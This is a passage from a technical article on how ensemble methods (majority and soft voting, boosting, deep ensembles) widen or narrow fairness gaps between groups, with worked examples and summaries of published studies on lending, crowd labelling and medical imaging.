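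The dataset affected the statistical parity difference (SPD) more than the type of ensemble did. Across seven types of ensemble, typical SPDs ranged from −0.65 to −0.81 on the Titanic data and from −0.07 to −0.11 on German Credit. Much of the Titanic gap exists because women were far more likely than men to survive, so an accurate model will have a large SPD on that data.

In the study's opening example, the gap of the nine-member German Credit ensemble shrank when two fair members were removed. This is consistent with the vote arithmetic, since a member with no gap can still change the outcome for disputed applicants. But the example only establishes that those two members were fair, so it doesn't show nine fair members producing an unfair vote. The ensemble is also atypical, with an SPD of −0.203 compared with a median of −0.08 for voting ensembles on this dataset. Switching from soft to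 hard voting changed the SPD by only 0.008, roughly the effect of one changed decision in a test set of about 300 people.

An ensemble trained on the Adult data shows the effect of confidence more clearly. It combines a logistic regression, a random forest, a nearest-neighbour model and a decision tree. Its SPD was −0.14 under a soft vote and −0.07 under a hard vote. Gohar and colleagues trace the difference to the decision tree, whose scores were always 0 or 1 while the other members' scores were spread in between. For an applicant to pass, the other three scores need to average just over 1/3 when the tree's score is 1, but over 2/3 when it is 0. This changed 558 of the 9,049 predictions.

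This example also calls for caution. The logistic regression, random forest and nearest-neighbour model already had SPDs between −0.06 and −0.08, so the soft vote enlarged an existing gap. The published figures for the decision tree are identical to those for the whole ensemble on every measure, under both kinds of vote. The tree's predictions shouldn't depend on the voting method, so this may be a copying error, and the tree's real gap is uncertain.

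The hard vote was also less accurate than the soft vote, at 81% compared with 83%, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.44 instead of 0.56. These figures imply that the hard vote correctly identified about 7% of all the people as high earners, while the soft vote identified about 11%. The hard vote's gap may be smaller partly because it predicted high earnings for fewer people. Hard voting also isn't always fairer, since another ensemble in the study had a smaller gap under a soft vote.

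### Members that only make sense together

In a boosting ensemble, each member votes on a different question, because each is trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. In gradient boosting, a common version, every member is a small decision tree that adds to or subtracts from a running score.

Suppose the lender approves applicants who score above zero. Among applicants who would repay, the first tree gives those in group A a score of +0.2 and those in group B a score of −0.2. The second tree adds 0.4 for repayers in group B and nothing for those in group A. On its own, the second tree would approve all the repayers in group B and none in group A. Together, the two trees give repayers in both groups a score of +0.2, which closes the gap. Removing the second tree because it failed a fairness test would bring the gap back.

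An auditor can instead test the running total after each tree. Gohar and colleagues found no single pattern in how gaps develop during training. On the Titanic data the gaps shrank as boosting continued, while on German Credit some of them grew. On Adult, the early trees were less unfair than the later ones. This helps explain why DART, a training method that ignores a random selection of earlier trees when it builds the next one, made the ensembles fairer on Adult and less fair on Titanic.

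Tree depth also affected fairness. One ensemble trained on the Titanic dataset, with trees only two levels deep, was much more unfair than similar ensembles with deeper trees. Sex was the most informative feature in the dataset, so trees that could use very few features relied heavily on it.

### Later tests of voting

More recent studies have asked related questions without repeating the same benchmark. *OxEnsemble* comes closest to directly testing fair members combined by a hard vote. It trained each member on a different part of a medical image dataset, then adjusted it on the remaining part to meet a fairness target, such as recall that differs by less than two percentage points between groups. Across three datasets, the vote's results generally stayed close to equal between groups, and the method balanced fairness and accuracy better than competing methods.

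The accompanying theory is more limited. It assumes that, among the truly positive patients in each group, a large majority for the right answer is at least as common as an equally large majority for the wrong one. Under that assumption, voting can't reduce recall in any group below the members' average for that group. So if every member finds at least 70% of the sick patients in each group, the vote does too. But voting preserves equal recall between groups only approximately. If three members each have 70% recall in both groups, their vote has 70% recall in group A if they agree about every patient there, but 78.4% in group B if they are independent.

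The researchers worry less about such a gap because it arises when one group does better than expected and no group does worse. This view is reasonable for diagnosis, where finding more sick patients in group B takes nothing away from group A. It is less convincing for a lender with a fixed budget, because approving more applicants in one group can leave fewer loans for the other.

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* found that combining models widened a gap between groups in 2017 mortgage applications from New York. Among applicants whose true label was positive, individual models wrongly gave a negative prediction to 10.1% of Hispanic or Latino applicants and 9.4% of the others, a gap of 0.7 points. One of the study's ensembles combined its models in two rounds of voting and made no prediction when they disagreed too much. It lowered the error rates to 8.0% and 5.8%, but the gap grew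 to 2.2 points. Some of that change may come from leaving out the disputed applicants. On the Adult dataset, the same method reduced the gap slightly, from 6.3 to 5.8 points, and the study found gaps close to zero on most of its tasks.

### What an auditor needs to measure

An auditor has to measure a voting system's final decisions in each group to find out whether it is fair. Measuring the members' approval rates isn't enough, even if each member's rates are exactly equal across groups. To explain a gap between groups or predict the effect of a different voting rule, the auditor also needs a record of how the members' decisions overlap within each group.

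For a hard vote, the auditor needs to count how many people in each group get zero, one, two or three yes votes. These counts give the group's approval rate whether the rule requires one, two or all three yes votes. Testing EOD requires separate counts for the people who would repay. For a soft vote, the auditor needs every member's score for each applicant, because the average depends on which scores occur together.

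All the members have to judge the same test cases. If three suppliers each certify a model on their own sample of applicants, their reports can't be combined to work out the overlap. The lender has to run all three models on one set of applicants, and again whenever it replaces or retrains one of them, since a new version can keep the old approval rate while approving different people. At the time of Gohar and colleagues' study, the machine learning libraries they examined had no built-in way to measure the fairness of an ensemble's members, either separately or in combination.

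## When a vote widens a small gap and when it closes it

Most members have small gaps between groups. A majority vote can widen a gap from ten percentage points to 36 or shrink it to almost nothing, depending mainly on how often the members are right about each group and how often they make the same mistakes.

### Two groups and 21 voters

Suppose 21 members vote on loan applications, and consider only the applicants who would repay. Each member recognises 55% of them in group A and 45% in group B, so each has an EOD of −0.10. Assume for now that the members' errors are independent. The vote recognises an applicant if at least 11 members do. If each member is right with probability p, then

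Vote's recall = Σ C(21,k) pᵏ(1 − p)²¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 11 to 21

where C(21,k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of 21. This gives a recall of 0.68 in group A and 0.32 in group B, so the vote's EOD is −0.36. If the members' recalls are 0.9 and 0.8 instead, the formula gives more than 0.99999 and 0.999, and the gap nearly vanishes.

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, explains why the two cases differ. It assumes that voters are independent and equally likely to be right. As voters are added, the majority's probability of being right rises toward 1 if each voter's is above one half and falls toward 0 if it is below. If members have a recall of 0.51 for one group and 0.49 for another, a large enough vote would therefore have a recall near 1 for the first group and near 0 for the second.

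The table shows the gap in recall, in percentage points, for independent voters.

| Members' recall in A and B | One member | 3 voters | 7 voters | 21 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 10 | 15.0 | 21.7 | 35.8 |
| 0.70 and 0.65 | 5 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| 0.90 and 0.80 | 10 | 7.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 |

In the middle row the gap grows before it shrinks, because group A's recall approaches 1 sooner than group B's. With 101 voters the gap is about a tenth of a point.

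A lemma from Singer and colleagues shows that if one independent voter becomes slightly more likely to say yes, the vote's approval rate rises by that amount times the probability that the other voters split evenly, since one vote changes the result only then. With 21 voters and recall near 0.5, the other 20 split ten to ten about 17.6% of the time, so a small gap shared by all 21 is multiplied by 21 × 0.176, or 3.7. When recall is near 0.8, the multiplier is only 0.04. A vote of 21 widens small gaps when recall is between about 0.32 and 0.68 and narrows them outside that range. A vote of three widens them when recall is between 0.21 and 0.79.

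The same calculation applies separately to applicants who would default. If each member approves 45% of these applicants in group A and 55% in group B, the vote approves 32% in group A and 68% in group B. The vote can therefore close the gap in recall while widening the gap in false positive rates.

### When members share their mistakes

Members' errors are rarely independent, and correlation between them can weaken both the widening and the closing of a gap. Suppose all 21 members copy a single judgement for a random half of the applicants and judge the rest independently. The vote's gap is then halfway between one member's gap and the gap under full independence. Recalls of 0.55 and 0.45 produce a gap of 23 points instead of 36, and recalls of 0.9 and 0.8 produce a gap of 5 points instead of 0.1.

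*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) argues that majority voting helps less as votes become more correlated. It considers algorithms that infer causes from data, and when these receive the same data and work on similar principles, their votes will be correlated. The paper suggests combining methods that are as different as possible.

Correlation can also make a vote worse than its members. Suppose every member recognises 70% of would-be repayers in group B, with a 90% chance of recognising a given applicant in the easy 60% of them and a 40% chance for one in the hard 40%. Even if the members judge each applicant independently, the vote recognises almost all of the easy applicants but only 17% of the hard ones, for a total recall of 67%. Adding more members would push this down towards 60%. In group A, if each member has a 70% chance of recognising any given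 would-be repayer, the vote recognises 97% of them.

*When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compares the members' disagreement rate, which limits how much a vote can change, with their average error rate. Networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly tended to disagree relatively little. On each of seven tasks, 25 copies of the language model BERT, trained from different starting points and then adapted to the task, had a disagreement rate below their error rate, and voting helped little. The trees in random forests disagreed more, and voting helped more. The table therefore probably overstates the effect of voting among large neural networks.

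### Competence

Theisen and colleagues looked for a condition that guarantees voting does no harm without assuming independence. Let W be the share of members that are wrong about a given case. They call an ensemble competent if, for every t from 0 to 1/2,

P(t ≤ W < 1/2) ≥ P(1/2 ≤ W ≤ 1 − t)

*OxEnsemble* paraphrases this as being more likely to be confidently right than confidently wrong. The formula also covers close votes, because when t is just under one half it compares only narrow correct majorities with narrow incorrect ones. With three members, it requires that the majority be right at least as often as it is wrong, and that 2–1 votes for the right answer be at least as common as 2–1 votes for the wrong answer.

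Theisen and colleagues prove that a competent ensemble's vote makes no more errors than its members do on average. In an ensemble of three, a 2–1 vote for the right answer corrects one member's error, while a 2–1 vote for the wrong answer overrules one member who was right. Unanimous votes change nothing, so the vote's accuracy exceeds the members' average by one third of the difference between the share of cases decided 2–1 correctly and the share decided 2–1 incorrectly.

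An appendix to the paper describes ensembles that violate the condition. In one with 21 members, 10 make no errors and the other 11 all miss the same fifth of the cases. The average member misses 10.5% of cases, but the vote misses 20%, close to the theoretical maximum of twice the members' average.

*How many classifiers do we need?* (Kim, Theisen and colleagues, 2024) points out that ties cause a technical problem, because the original condition fails if even a few cases split the members equally, as can happen with an even number of members. The paper shows that a fixed tie-breaking rule and a slightly weaker condition give the same guarantee. An odd number of members avoids ties in yes-or-no decisions.

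Competence held in most of the tests that Theisen and colleagues ran, on several kinds of model and data. The exceptions were two of the seven BERT tasks, where the violations were small and might have been noise from small test sets. But these tests measured competence over whole datasets, and an ensemble can be competent overall without being competent for a minority group. The next table gives an example with three members.

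| Per 100 would-be repayers | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Members' average recall | Vote's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 90% |
| Group B | 75 | 5 | 20 | 0 | 85% | 80% |

If nine out of ten people who would repay belong to group A, 18.5% of all cases are 2–1 votes for the right answer and 6.5% are 2–1 votes for the wrong one. The ensemble passes the test overall, but voting lowers group B's recall by five points.

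Competence also makes information about pairs of members more useful. In a competent ensemble, the vote's error rate is at most twice the chance that two randomly drawn members are both wrong, where the same member may be drawn twice. That chance is 9.4% in both rows of the table, so the limit is 19%. The vote misses 10% of would-be repayers in group A and 20% in group B. It can exceed the limit in group B only because the ensemble isn't competent there. Kim and colleagues found that multiplying by 4/3 instead of two usually gave a high enough limit for image networks that fit their training data perfectly, but they didn't test groups separately.

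### What carries over from members to the vote

*OxEnsemble* guarantees that a minimum recall carries over to the vote if the ensemble is competent on the sick patients in each group. Accuracy on these patients is recall, so the theorem about competent ensembles applies to each group separately.

How far apart the groups' recalls can move depends on the members' errors and disagreements. Let L be the share of a group's sick patients that the members miss on average, and let D be the chance that two randomly drawn members disagree about one of these patients. The results from Theisen and colleagues imply that

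L − D ≤ share missed by the vote ≤ the smaller of L and 2L − D

Suppose the members miss 10% of sick patients in group A and 12% in group B, and the disagreement rate D is 6% in both. The vote then misses between 4% and 10% in group A and between 6% and 12% in group B, so the two-point gap could grow to eight. In general, the vote's gap is at most the members' gap plus the disagreement rate in the group that benefits more from the vote.

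The researchers consider their version of this bound pessimistic, and note that it tightens as the members' errors fall. A high minimum recall also limits the gap directly. If every member finds at least 95% of sick patients in both groups and the ensemble is competent in both, the vote's recall is between 95% and 100% in each, so the gap is at most five points. With a minimum of 70%, the gap could be as large as 30 points. The researchers conclude that the approach guarantees that fairness isn't degraded, which is true of minimum recall, but a gap in recall can still grow within the bound.

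The remaining result is about when competence can be expected. If the members' errors are independent and each member's recall is above 0.5 in a group, the ensemble is competent there. When all n members have the same recall p, the proof compares two probabilities:

Exactly s members wrong: C(n,s) pⁿ⁻ˢ(1 − p)ˢ

Exactly s members right: C(n,s) pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ

If s is less than half of n and p is above 0.5, the probability on the first line is larger, so every size of majority is more likely to favour the right answer than the wrong one. If the members have different recalls, the researchers match each pattern that has s errors with one that has n − s errors, made by changing some correct votes to wrong ones. Each change makes the pattern less likely. When every member's recall is below 0.5, each change makes the pattern more likely, so every size of majority is more likely to favour the wrong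 answer, as happened to group B in the example with recalls of 0.55 and 0.45.

A lender or hospital can only estimate recall from a sample, so it needs a margin above 0.5. *OxEnsemble* derives the recall that a member should reach on validation data, meaning data held back from training for making adjustments:

Required recall = 0.5 + ½ z √(1/m + 1/n)

Here m and n are the numbers of positive cases from the smallest group in the validation and test sets, and z depends on the desired confidence. With 20 positive cases in each set and 95% confidence, the required recall is 0.76. The calculation covers one member at a time, so the chance that at least one member falls short is higher in an ensemble of 21.

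### How *OxEnsemble* builds its members

Reducing a gap reliably requires data that the model didn't train on, but holding data back leaves less for training, which hurts small groups most. *OxEnsemble* first sets aside a test set, then divides the remaining images into folds with the same mix of diagnoses and groups. Each member holds out a different fold for fairness adjustments, so the ensemble as a whole can use all of these images for both training and adjustment.

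The members share a backbone, the large part of an image network that converts a picture into numerical features. The study took EfficientNetV2, already trained on a general collection of images, and left it unchanged. Each member adds several small output layers, called heads. One predicts whether the patient has the disease, and the others predict which group the patient belongs to.

The method then merges each member's heads into one by taking a weighted sum of their outputs plus a constant. It chooses the weights on the held-out images to maximize accuracy while the member meets a fairness target, such as recall of at least 70% in every group. Giving weight to the predicted group shifts the cut-off for patients who appear to belong to it, so the member can act much as if it had group-specific thresholds without needing a record of anyone's group at prediction time.

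Finally, the 21 members vote and the majority decides. The backbone processes each image only once, so a prediction takes 5.8 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 5.4 for a single model. Training takes about 32 minutes instead of 8.5.

### Does a shared backbone break the guarantee?

The 21 members are unlikely to make independent errors because they share a backbone. If the backbone produces similar features for a cancerous mole and a harmless one, every member works from the same misleading features. Independent errors are implausible even with separate backbones, because a patient whom one member misses is likely to be harder for the others too.

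The accuracy figures suggest that the errors are strongly correlated. OxonFair, the existing toolkit whose procedure *OxEnsemble* uses to adjust each member, reached accuracies between 62.3% and 67.9% on the study's three datasets when applied to a single model. If 21 independent members were right this often about both sick and healthy patients, their vote would be right roughly 88% to 96% of the time. *OxEnsemble* reached between 64.2% and 70.7%. Increasing the ensemble from 3 members to 21 also made no consistent difference, although the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a modest effect.

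Competence doesn't require independence, however, and the researchers measured it directly. On two datasets, no group was competent when recall was below 0.5, and violations were low above that level. The ensembles were competent on the test set when the minimum recall was at least 0.7, but results were mixed below that. These measurements are better evidence for the method than the independence proof because they come from members that share a backbone.

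The results also rest on few patients. In Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin images, the smallest group has 60 positive examples. The study used a third of the data for validation and a quarter for testing, so about 20 of those examples were in the validation set and 15 in the test set. For samples of that size, the formula requires a recall of 0.78 at 95% confidence, which is above the researchers' threshold of 0.7. They acknowledge that they didn't have enough data to find the lowest recall threshold that ensures competence in practice.

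### Results on medical images

The study tested skin cancer detection across age groups on HAM10000, skin diagnosis across skin tones on Fitzpatrick17k, and glaucoma detection across racial groups on FairVLMed. Its main measure for the two skin datasets was FairAUC, which is the highest accuracy a method achieves while every group meets a minimum recall, averaged over many minimums between 0.5 and 1.

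| FairAUC | Fitzpatrick17k | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model without fairness constraints | 51.3% | 65.7% |
| Plain ensemble | 57.0% | 69.8% |
| *OxEnsemble* | 67.7% | 71.1% |

The plain ensemble is the same method without the fairness adjustment, so the table separates the effect of voting from the effect of making the members fair. On HAM10000, voting accounts for most of the improvement, and fair members add only 1.3 points. On Fitzpatrick17k, fair members add 10.7 points, nearly twice as much as voting does. Setting group-specific thresholds after the vote raises the plain ensemble's score on Fitzpatrick17k to only 58.9%.

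On FairVLMed the target was equal recall, for which the theory gives only a loose bound. *OxEnsemble* was the only method to keep the gap below four points, and most of the others could not meet a limit tighter than about six. A plain ensemble with group-specific thresholds had a gap above 11 points. Plain ensembles without correction were slightly more accurate than *OxEnsemble*, but reducing the gap from six points to under five lowered accuracy by less than one point.

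The vote didn't always come closer to its fairness target than a single model did. On Fitzpatrick17k, *OxEnsemble* had a fairness violation of 0.057, while the single model, OxonFair, had one of 0.048, where zero is best. *OxEnsemble* was more accurate there, at 0.642 compared with 0.623. It had the smaller violation on the other two datasets, at 0.067 compared with 0.082 on HAM10000 and 0.009 compared with 0.011 on FairVLMed. Fitzpatrick17k is also the dataset on which fair members raised FairAUC the most. FairAUC rewards accuracy as well as meeting the minimum recall, so a method can score well on it without having the smallest violation.

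### Larger crowds and the true labels

Singer and colleagues study votes among people, such as online workers who label comments as toxic or predict whether defendants will reoffend. Their bound for small crowds allows small gaps in the same direction to add up. They also examine how the consensus changes as the number of annotators grows.

The SPD of the consensus and the SPD of the true labels can differ in size by at most the sum of the consensus's error rates in the two groups. If the consensus is wrong about 3% of cases in group A and 5% in group B, the two SPDs differ in size by at most eight percentage points. If both error rates fall to zero as the crowd grows, the consensus's SPD approaches that of the true labels.

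A majority vote eliminates the errors if enough of the annotators are reliable. The theorem assumes that annotators err independently on a given item and are each as accurate on positive cases as on negative ones. In the worst case, the unreliable annotators are always wrong, so the reliable ones must be numerous and accurate enough to keep the crowd's average accuracy above one half. Reliable annotators who are right 75% of the time must make up more than two thirds of the crowd, rising to more than five sixths if they are right only 60% of the time.

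This has to be true for every kind of item in both groups, which is a stronger requirement than good average accuracy. If most annotators mistake harmless comments in a particular dialect for toxic ones, a larger crowd will make the same mistake more consistently.

A vote weighted by each annotator's reliability can use even annotators who are usually wrong, because it can count their answers in reverse. In theory, its errors disappear as the crowd grows, as long as the annotators' accuracies don't approach 50% too quickly. But somebody has to know or estimate how reliable each annotator is for each group.

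In simulated crowds of 3 to 40 annotators, the statistical parity difference (SPD) of the consensus labels approached that of the true labels when most annotators were reliable. When most were wrong more often than right, the weighted vote still converged to that value, but the majority vote did not. When all the annotators were between 49% and 51% accurate, the weighted vote failed because of errors in estimating their reliability.

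In the simulation with reliable annotators, the majority vote enlarged the gap in crowds of fewer than 15. This weakly supports the claim that small crowds accumulate bias. Half of the true labels in each group were positive, and each annotator was equally accurate on positive and negative cases, so by symmetry the majority's expected SPD is zero for any odd number of annotators. Any enlargement must come from sampling noise or from crowds of 8 and 10, where votes can tie. The paper counts ties as positive, and ties are more common in the group that annotators judge less accurately.

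Even a consensus that converges to the true labels reproduces any difference between the groups' base rates. Like the lender with perfect foresight, it has an EOD of zero but a nonzero SPD when those rates differ. A large, reliable crowd therefore removes only the gaps caused by annotators' errors.

Two groups can receive yes votes at different rates even if every annotator treats identical items identically. In an example from Singer and colleagues, an annotator says yes to 80% of items of one type and 20% of items of another, regardless of group. The first type makes up three quarters of one group's items and one quarter of the other's, so the annotator says yes to 65% of one group and 35% of the other. Adding more annotators like this one wouldn't bring the two rates together. To meet a limit on SPD when the true rates differ, the researchers add a correction after the vote, which changes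 the cut-off for each group and sometimes randomises decisions that fall exactly on it.

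## Deep ensembles: why one group can gain more than another

A lender can build a deep ensemble by training one neural network ten times on the same repayment records, with a different random start each time. The ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network. Some researchers have found that the groups with the worst results gain most from this, while others have found that the group already ahead often gains most.

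### What averaging removes

Training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in a random order. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) reviews research finding that networks settle on different solutions when they start differently. Two networks can fit the training data equally well and still give the same new applicant different scores, such as 0.75 and 0.45.

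Averaging the scores of several networks reduces the variation caused by chance in training. Suppose an applicant in group A would repay a loan, and applicants who score below 0.5 are refused. Across training runs, this applicant's score averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, a single network refuses the applicant about 31% of the time. Averaging ten networks cuts the standard deviation to 0.06, so the ensemble refuses the applicant only about 6% of the time. Suppose an applicant in group B would also repay and has the same average score, but a standard deviation of only 0.05. A single network refuses this applicant about 2% of the time, and the ensemble almost never does. The ensemble helps the applicant in group A far more because that applicant's score varied more from one network to the next.

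Averaging can also make a wrong decision more likely. If the applicant in group A had an average score of 0.45, a single network would approve the loan 40% of the time and the ensemble only 21%. As the lender adds networks, the ensemble's score for each applicant approaches the average over all possible training runs, even when that average is on the wrong side of the threshold. Accuracy rises if the average is on the right side for most of the disputed applicants.

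Researchers still dispute why ensembling works so well for large networks. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, question whether explanations developed for smaller models apply to large ones. In their analysis, the variation among members' predictions reflects how predictions would change with a larger model, rather than uncertainty in the usual sense.

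### Measuring predictive diversity

Predictive diversity measures how much the members' predictions differ on the same case. Let p₁ to p_N be the probabilities that N networks give to the correct answer. Then

Diversity = log((p₁ + … + p_N)/N) − (log p₁ + … + log p_N)/N

Averaging this over all the cases in a group gives the group's average predictive diversity. The value is zero when the networks assign the same probability to the correct answer, and positive otherwise.

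Suppose two networks give a borrower who would repay scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Their average is 0.6, which has a natural logarithm of −0.511. The logarithms of the two scores are −0.105 and −1.204, which average −0.655. The diversity is the difference, −0.511 + 0.655 = 0.144. With scores of 0.65 and 0.55, the average is still 0.6 but the diversity is only 0.003.

Networks usually learn by minimising log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) defines diversity as the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss. In the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the members' average loss is 0.655 and the ensemble's is 0.511, so averaging reduces the loss by 0.144. If the members have the same average loss in two groups, the ensemble will have a lower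 loss in the group with more diversity.

A lower loss doesn't always mean better decisions. Scores of 0.6 and 0.2 also have a diversity of 0.144, because the formula depends only on the ratio between them. But their average is 0.4, so the ensemble refuses an applicant whom one network would have approved. With scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the ensemble approves an applicant whom one network would have refused. Diversity therefore shows where averaging can change decisions, but whether the change is to approval or refusal depends on which side of the threshold the average falls.

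It's also hard to create useful diversity on purpose. Jeffares and colleagues trained all the members together to minimise the ensemble's loss. The networks learned to shift their predictions in opposite directions, which made them look diverse on the training data but didn't help on new data. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, five networks trained together reached 62.7% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for five trained separately.

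### Gains for the worst classes

In *FAIR-Ensemble*, Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) reported that fairness "naturally emerges" from deep ensembles. Most of their tests used CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, two collections of small photographs sorted into classes such as kinds of animal or vehicle. They identified the ten classes that a single network classified most accurately and the ten it classified least accurately, then measured how accuracy on each set changed with an ensemble of 20 networks. They also measured how often two networks classified the same image differently. The table gives their results for ResNet18, a common image network.

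| | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of 20 networks | How often two networks disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, best ten classes | 92.0% | 94.2% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR100, worst ten classes | 49.7% | 59.1% | 39.9% |
| TinyImageNet, best ten classes | 84.2% | 86.6% | 9.2% |
| TinyImageNet, worst ten classes | 16.6% | 24.8% | 33.2% |

The worst classes gained eight or nine points, while the best gained about two. The networks disagreed far more about images in the worst classes, which means many of their mistakes on those images depended on luck. Average accuracy levelled off after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst classes kept improving, in some cases up to 50 networks. Ko and colleagues therefore recommend using as many networks as possible.

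Part of the gain in the worst ten classes may come from how those classes were chosen. If a network does unusually badly on a class by chance, almost any other network will do better on it, and so will an ensemble. This could exaggerate the improvement, although it probably doesn't explain all of it.

The study also included a test on groups of people, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Twenty networks learned to recognise blond hair. About 15% of the people in the data are blond, and only 6% of those are men, so the networks saw few examples of blond men. The ensemble more than doubled accuracy on blond men, from 9.4% for a single network to 21.8%, while accuracy on the whole task rose from 92.0% to 94.0%. Because everyone in this group is blond, accuracy here is the same as recall, so the ensemble still missed nearly four out of five blond men.

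Ko and colleagues also changed one source of randomness at a time. The order of the training images accounted for most of the differences between the networks, while changing the starting weights alone had little effect. In many of the tests, varying only the order brought the best and worst classes closer together than varying everything did. This may depend on training settings, since networks trained with larger steps are more sensitive to the order.

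### Protected groups and harder tasks

Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, tested whether the same benefit extends to groups such as men and women. They began with artificial patients, labelled male or female and healthy or diseased. This let them control each group's share of the training data and how hard the task was for that group, either of which might cause a gap. To make the task harder for women, they gave up to half of the women in the training data the wrong diagnosis. They also varied the share of men from 0% to 100%.

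For each setting, they trained 20 networks that differed only in their random start, and repeated this on five splits of the data. To measure ensembles of a given size, they drew 500 random selections of that size from the 20 networks and averaged the results.

In one setting tested by Claucich and colleagues, men made up 20% of the training data and 40% of the women were mislabeled. Single networks were 1.9 percentage points less accurate for men than for women. Combining 20 networks reduced the gap to about zero and raised overall accuracy from 75.3% to 78.3%. Accuracy improved for both groups, which matters in medicine because many methods reduce a gap partly by making predictions worse for the group that is ahead. Claucich and colleagues report that ensembles narrowed the gap and helped both groups at every noise level and every mix of men and women they tried.

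The artificial data also provided a warning about balanced training data. When 25% of the women's labels were wrong, training on equal numbers of men and women gave the smaller gap, by 1.3 points. When 40% were wrong, training on 20% men and 80% women gave a gap 10.6 points smaller than balanced data did. With 40 wrong labels in every 100, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by only 20, so a network needs many more examples to learn the real pattern. The mix that minimised the gap also gave the highest overall accuracy. (A lender that collects equal numbers of records from two groups could therefore leave one of them behind if its records are less reliable.)

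The researchers found similar patterns in real images. They trained networks to recognise blond hair, sampling from a version of CelebA in which half the men and half the women were blond. Blond hair was harder to recognise in men. Training on 80% men instead of 50% reduced the accuracy gap between men and women by 3.4 points. With that mix, an ensemble raised accuracy by 1.5 points for men and 0.7 for women, which narrowed the gap by a further 0.8 points.

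On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the task was to detect cloudy areas in the lungs. When the training data was 40% men and 60% women, single networks were less accurate for women. As the ensemble grew, accuracy for women overtook accuracy for men. The gap was smallest with three networks and then widened in women's favour, so following the advice to use as many networks as possible doesn't always minimise the gap.

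These real-image tests have limits. The researchers highlighted training mixes they had already found to work well, and they judged difficulty by which group did worse with balanced data. As they acknowledge, a group might do worse for another reason, such as having more varied images. They also measured only accuracy, which combines errors on positive and negative cases.

### Wider gaps on faces and X-rays

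Schweighofer and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained 1,000 networks, ten for each combination of five network designs, four prediction targets and five repetitions. Each ensemble had ten members. Three targets were a person's age, gender and race in photographs from FairFace, a collection of more than 100,000 faces. They tested these networks on other FairFace images and on UTKFace, which has photographs from different sources. The fourth target was whether a chest X-ray in CheXpert showed no abnormality.

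They divided people into two groups by age, gender or race, with 40 as the age cut-off. On the face datasets, they trained networks to predict one of these traits and tested for gaps between the groups defined by each of the other two. This gave six tasks per face dataset, and three more on CheXpert brought the total to 15. The table shows some of the results for ResNet50, a deeper version of ResNet18. Each cell gives the average for single networks, then the value for the ensemble. Gaps are absolute values.

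| Test images and target | Groups | Accuracy | SPD | EOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, age | Men and women | 0.794 → 0.816 | 0.173 → 0.194 | 0.153 → 0.171 |
| FairFace, gender | Younger and older | 0.899 → 0.913 | 0.142 → 0.142 | 0.114 → 0.107 |
| FairFace, race | Younger and older | 0.873 → 0.888 | 0.040 → 0.036 | 0.040 → 0.045 |
| FairFace, gender | White and non-white | 0.899 → 0.913 | 0.010 → 0.009 | 0.003 → 0.003 |
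| UTKFace, race | Younger and older | 0.822 → 0.843 | 0.118 → 0.132 | 0.073 → 0.080 |

For age and gender on FairFace, accuracy rose by 0.022. SPD also rose by 0.022 (the rounded values in the table differ by 0.021), its largest increase on any task. SPD rose by at least 0.009 in five of the 15 tasks and changed by no more than 0.004 in the other ten. Some tasks became slightly fairer, though in one of them, race prediction across age groups on FairFace, SPD fell while EOD rose. Changes on CheXpert were small, probably because averaging improved the predictions there only slightly. The largest was a 0.008 increase in EOD between age groups.

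The error rates help explain how accuracy and SPD could rise together. In the task with age and gender, averaging increased recall for men and reduced their false positive rate. These changes cancelled out, so the share of men who got the positive answer stayed about the same. Women's recall didn't change, but their false positive rate fell more than men's, so fewer women got the positive answer and SPD rose. Predictions became more accurate for both groups, but only men's recall rose, which increased EOD.

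The increase in SPD doesn't seem to come from the ensemble getting closer to a real difference between the groups, which can happen when a system becomes more accurate. The paper describes FairFace as having no difference in base rates, but the members' SPD is larger than their gaps in both recall and false positive rate, which is impossible if the base rates are equal. The published gaps imply that the base rate was roughly 11 percentage points higher for men. A perfect classifier would therefore have an SPD of about 0.11, and the ensemble's SPD is further from that value than the members' SPD.

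Whether this harms anyone depends on whether we compare each group with its own results under a single model or with the other group. Schweighofer and colleagues found that accuracy rose for both groups in every task, and that recall didn't fall significantly for any group. Someone who cares only about how well the system serves the worse-off group would prefer the ensemble, but someone who cares about the difference between groups might not. If a positive prediction in the age task meant approving a loan, the ensemble would approve more of the men who would repay but no more of the women who would.

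Most of the significant changes occurred in tasks where the members already had substantial gaps. These results are therefore evidence that averaging can amplify unfairness, but not that fair members can produce an unfair ensemble. The networks had no fairness constraints, which is why *OxEnsemble* describes most earlier work on ensemble fairness as observational. In the tasks where the members were closest to fair, such as predicting gender for white and non-white people, both the members' and the ensembles' gaps were near zero. Voting theory allows much larger changes, but ten networks with the same design and training data may disagree in similar ways about both groups.

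### Changing diversity directly

Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that averaging benefits groups unequally because the networks' predictions are more diverse for one group than for another. In the face and X-ray tasks they examined, average diversity differed widely between groups where the gaps changed, and only slightly where the gaps did not change significantly. This is only a correlation, so they also built a task in which they could control the difference in diversity.

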